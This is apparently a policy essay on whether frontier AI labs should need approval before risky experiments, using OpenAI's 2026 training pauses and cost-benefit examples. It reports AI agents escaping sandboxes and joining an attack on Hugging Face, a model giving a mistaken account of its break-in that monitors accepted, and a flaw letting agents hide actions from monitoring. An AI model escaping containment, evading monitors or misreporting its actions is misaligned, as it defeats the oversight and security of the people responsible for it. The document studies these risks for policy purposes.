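Idle computing power could cost more, but large companies usually have other jobs to run. When OpenAI held back its largest run in August, Fortune reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Suppose a company has reserved 10,000 chips for a training run, and each would rent for $3 an hour. Leaving them all unused for 14 days would waste about $10 million. If other jobs filled 90% of that time, the waste would fall to about $1 million. A company that applied for approval while its previous run was still going might waste almost nothing.

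Falling behind competitors matters a great deal to the company, but less to everyone else. If OpenAI falls two weeks behind Anthropic, it loses customers to Anthropic. The public loses only if useful products arrive later, or if the company that pulls ahead is less careful. A regulator should therefore give this loss less weight than the company would.

The harm from delaying a safety finding depends on what the company does with the model in the meantime. If staff are already using it widely, going two more weeks without knowing how well it can hack is dangerous, and the approval rule may do more harm than good. If the company holds back wide internal use until the test is over, the main loss is time. Requiring approval for the hacking test would therefore work best alongside a rule against wide internal use before the test is finished.

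### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI paused parts of its work several times between July and October, and these pauses provide some of the few real figures on what a frontier developer loses by waiting. News reports sometimes treat separate pauses as one.

| What OpenAI stopped | When it stopped | When it resumed | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models running code or using online tools in research clusters | Late July | Job by job | Varied |
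| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | After the July break-in | Apparently by August 18 | Two weeks |
| Astra work that fell short of new security rules | August 7 | Job by job; much of it was still paused on August 18 | Varied |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | By August 18 | August 28 | At least ten days |
| Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Between September 20 and 27 | October 1 | Four to eleven days |

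The August dates are confusing because OpenAI was responding to the Hugging Face break-in and the results of its tests on Astra at the same time. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, OpenAI wrote that it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, but it later dated that decision August 7. The Astra pause began then and was separate from the two-week training pause. On August 18, OpenAI described the two-week pause in the past tense but did not say when it had started or ended.

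OpenAI has not given a starting date for the hold on its largest run either. If the hold began on or after July 20, when staff linked their models to the Hugging Face attack, it lasted at most about five and a half weeks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) confirms that the run was still on hold on August 18.

The last pause followed another escape. An agent in a training run was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web, but it reached a public chatbot service. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) dates the escape to September 20. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, an early version of a Reuters story, gives September 2. The later version, BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), gives only the month. September 20 is more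 likely to be right, because Prokerala's story quotes OpenAI's incident report and appeared a week after that date.

OpenAI stopped the affected run and later extended the pause to its other most capable models. This probably interrupted the largest run again, less than a month after OpenAI had let it go ahead. According to both Reuters versions, training resumed on October 1, although OpenAI didn't announce this until October 23.

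OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to frontier research, but it gave no dollar figure. It estimated that its new monitoring required computing equal to roughly 20% of the inference computing being monitored, though this varied substantially between workloads. Inference computing is the computing needed to run a model, as opposed to updating it in training. Monitoring's share of a company's total computing is smaller. If the monitored work made up 30% of the total, monitoring would add about 6%. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) overstated the share as a fifth of an entire computing cluster, as did Constantin, who wrote of "a fifth of the machine".

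A company that relied entirely on live monitoring and later review would also pay for monitoring. Monitoring is therefore a cost of prior authorization only if a reviewer requires monitoring that the company would otherwise have skipped.

The pauses came after something had gone wrong, or after a model had turned out to be more dangerous than expected, so they are a poor guide to how much delay routine approval would cause. Some of them support routine approval, because it might have prevented them. Suppose an accident forces a company to halt 200 experiments for 14 days, a delay of 2,800 experiment-days. Reviewing 100 risky experiments a year for 14 days each would add 1,400 experiment-days of delay a year. In this invented example, review would save as much time as it took if it prevented one such halt every two years.

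It is uncertain how many of OpenAI's pauses a reviewer could have prevented. A reviewer who had closed the shared server in ExploitGym's test environment might have prevented the July break-in and the pauses that followed from it. But Astra's hacking ability would have required stronger security even if nothing had escaped. The September pause is more discouraging, because OpenAI already had a safety case for the training run. According to the incident report, OpenAI assumed in that document that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitors would detect any attempt that succeeded. A reviewer who accepted the first assumption without testing it would have delayed the run but not prevented the pause.

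### When approval is worth the delay

Approval is worthwhile if

accidents prevented × harm per accident > cost of delay + cost of administration

An example with illustrative numbers shows how much depends on which experiments the reviewers see. A company runs 10,000 experiments a year, ten of which would each cause a $20 million accident if nobody reviewed them. Delaying one experiment by a day costs $10,000.

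A two-day check on every experiment would cause 20,000 experiment-days of delay, at a cost of $200 million. If each check also took $2,000 of staff time, the total would be $220 million. If such quick checks prevented half the accidents, the company would avoid $100 million in harm, less than half of what it spent.

The alternative is a 14-day review of the riskiest 1%, much like the full panel in a tiered system. Reviewing 100 experiments causes 1,400 experiment-days of delay, which cost $14 million. If each review also costs $60,000 in staff time, the total is $20 million. Suppose this slower review prevents 80% of the accidents that the reviewed experiments would otherwise cause. If all ten dangerous experiments are among the 100, it prevents eight accidents and avoids $160 million in harm.

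But somebody has to pick out the 100, and whatever filter they use will miss some of the dangerous experiments. The table shows what happens as the filter misses more of them. The last column gives the accident size above which the company would do better to check every experiment for two days.

| Share of dangerous experiments missed | Accidents prevented | Harm avoided, minus the $20 million cost | Checking everything is better if each accident costs more than |
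|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | $140 million | Never better |
| 25% | 6 | $100 million | Never better |
| 50% | 4 | $60 million | $200 million |
| 75% | 2 | $20 million | About $67 million |
| 90% | 0.8 | A loss of $4 million | About $48 million |

The targeted review is worthwhile if the filter misses less than 87.5% of the dangerous experiments. If it misses less than 37.5%, the targeted review both costs less and prevents more accidents than the quick check on everything, so it is the better choice however large the accidents are. Above 37.5%, the quick check prevents more accidents but costs more. If the filter misses half, for example, checking everything prevents one more accident a year for an extra $200 million.

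Random audits of exempt experiments could show what share the filter misses, but dangerous experiments are rare, so the sample would have to be large. If one in every 2,000 exempt experiments were dangerous, a sample of 200 would have only about a 10% chance of including one.

The example favors targeted review by assuming that every day of delay costs the same. The riskiest experiments are often the largest and most urgent, so delaying one by a day may cost far more than delaying a routine fine-tune. If each day of delay cost $100,000 for the riskiest 1%, the review would cost $146 million a year and would be worthwhile only if the filter missed less than about 9%.

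A $20 million accident, however, is small compared with those that worry many supporters of prior authorization. If an experiment could cause a pandemic that did $10 trillion in harm, a targeted review with an 80% chance of preventing it would be worth the $200,000 price in the original example, even if the chance of the experiment causing the pandemic were only one in 40 million. Nobody can estimate such a small chance with any confidence, so we can't use the rule to decide whether society should require approval for the most dangerous work. It is more useful for comparing two ways of reviewing the same experiments.

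Who makes this calculation also matters. A company that counted only its own losses might reject a review that was clearly worthwhile for the public. A regulator might demand too much review, because people will blame it for an accident but rarely for delaying an experiment by two weeks.

### If competitors don't wait

The most common objection to waiting for approval is that competitors won't wait. A company that waits may lose its lead to a rival with looser rules, which would then have the same dangerous models and be less careful with them. Countries could face the same problem.

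OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident somewhat supports this. The company expects many models from other developers, including open-source ones, to have comparable abilities soon. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters in August that OpenAI felt an urgency to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", according to Axios. If criminals will have such models within months, delaying the hacking test also delays learning how to defend against them.

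The loss depends on how long the wait is. If a company is three months ahead of its rivals, one two-week review uses up about 15% of its lead, and six in a row would use up nearly all of it. A company only a few days ahead would lose its whole lead during one review.

Common rules, set by law or by shared checkpoints like those OpenAI proposed, would deal with much of this. They would not bind a developer in a country that refused to join, but controls on advanced chips might slow that developer down. And China already requires ethics committees to approve some AI research.

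A limited wait is also easier to accept than an open-ended one. The 60 to 90 day wait Amodei proposed applies to one use of a new model, and a company can plan around a date it knows in advance. An approval process with no deadline prevents that planning and lets a slow reviewer stop work without refusing it.

The competition argument is weakened further because companies use models internally long before releasing them. A two-week review of the hacking test would have fit into the six weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The review would have delayed the announcement only if the company had left the test until the end of that period or needed its results for other work.

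Some experiments, such as those on the internal prototype in the Hugging Face attack, aren't tied to a release that review could delay. OpenAI (2026) says it deactivated and encrypted the prototype after the incident and restricted researchers' access to it. Two weeks of review would have taken some of OpenAI's research time, but no customer was waiting for that model.

This reply doesn't work as well for a model that helps build its successor. The company may gain most from such a model before release, so each week of waiting could slow the research that keeps it ahead. Lifland's group estimated that a 14-day wait would cause a two-week delay. That would matter little if the company's rivals waited too, but it could matter in a close race if they didn't.

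Britain shows why a smaller country may hesitate to be the first to require testing before release. Companies voluntarily give its AI Security Institute access to frontier models before releasing them. According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, the minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in July that legislation could eventually be part of the government's approach. By August the government had not announced mandatory testing. According to ITPro's *Reports*, Narayan called the country's early access "really, really unique", said only the United States shared it, and wanted to concentrate on public safety instead of "obsessing only with the mechanism".

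A British law requiring approval before a risky experiment would not apply to tests that American companies run in California. It could also make companies less willing to share unreleased models with the institute. Britain might therefore lose useful information and prevent few accidents. The United States is in a stronger position to act alone, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all American.

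### Review at the speed of automated research

AI is making research faster, so researchers lose more progress during the same wait than they used to. Anthropic's private estimate in the summer was that AI had sped up its research by a little less than a factor of two. At exactly two, researchers lose as much progress in a 14-day wait as they did in 28 days before, and at ten they would lose as much as they did in 140 days.

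The number of experiments may also grow. If the company in the example ran 100,000 experiments a year instead of 10,000, the riskiest 1% would be 1,000. If five people spent three days reviewing each one, the reviews would take 15,000 working days, which is a year's work for about 70 people. A frontier developer could afford 70 reviewers but might struggle to find that many who understood the work.

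Waiting is a more serious problem when experiments depend on one another. Suppose research agents run ten one-hour experiments, each of which depends on the result of the one before. They would finish in ten hours without review, but in about 20 weeks if each experiment first had to go through a 14-day review. Reviews that take weeks would be unworkable for this kind of research if every experiment needed one.

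A panel could instead approve the whole project once, with limits on network access, computing power and the models the agents may train. The agents could then run any number of experiments within those limits, and the project would need a new review only to exceed one of them. The company's systems would have to enforce the limits automatically, since no person could keep up with hundreds of agents.

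Reviews lasting weeks are still realistic for rare, large steps, such as letting an untested model attack a realistic practice network for the first time. A company takes few of these steps in a year, even if its agents run thousands of smaller experiments a day. Catching a mistake early also matters more when research is faster. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face within days, and a faster or larger group could do more damage before anyone noticed.

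AI could speed up the reviewing too. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before training resumed, according to BNN Bloomberg. One flaw, in the widely used compression program Brotli, could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. If the escape happened on September 20, this work took eleven days at most. The pause produced useful safety findings, though it delayed others.

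This was a test of containment, which suits AI review because an agent either gets out or doesn't. Judging whether an experiment is worth its risk is harder to automate because nobody can quickly check the answer. The reviewing model may also share the blind spots of the model under review, particularly if the same company trained both. For example, Anthropic's monitors accepted Mythos 5's mistaken account of its break-in.

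Outside evaluators have also found serious weaknesses in automated oversight. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators it had since patched all those that affected the safeguards it was using, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. An AI reviewer that relied on the monitoring records could have approved further work without detecting that some actions were missing.

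OpenAI's monitoring system is one example of how people and AI might divide the work. Simple detectors check a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of an important security boundary, the system alerts staff. OpenAI expects that models will soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models.

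A review before an experiment could follow the same pattern. AI agents would attack the test network, search the records for earlier escapes and compare the application with what the machines can connect to. This might take hours. A person would then read the results and decide whether the experiment should go ahead, spending more time on the few cases that combined a strong model with a serious possible harm. For the hacking test, the wait might fall from two weeks to a day or two. The company would spend more on computing, and somebody would still have to check the AI reviewers, perhaps with the same planted flaws that could test human reviewers.
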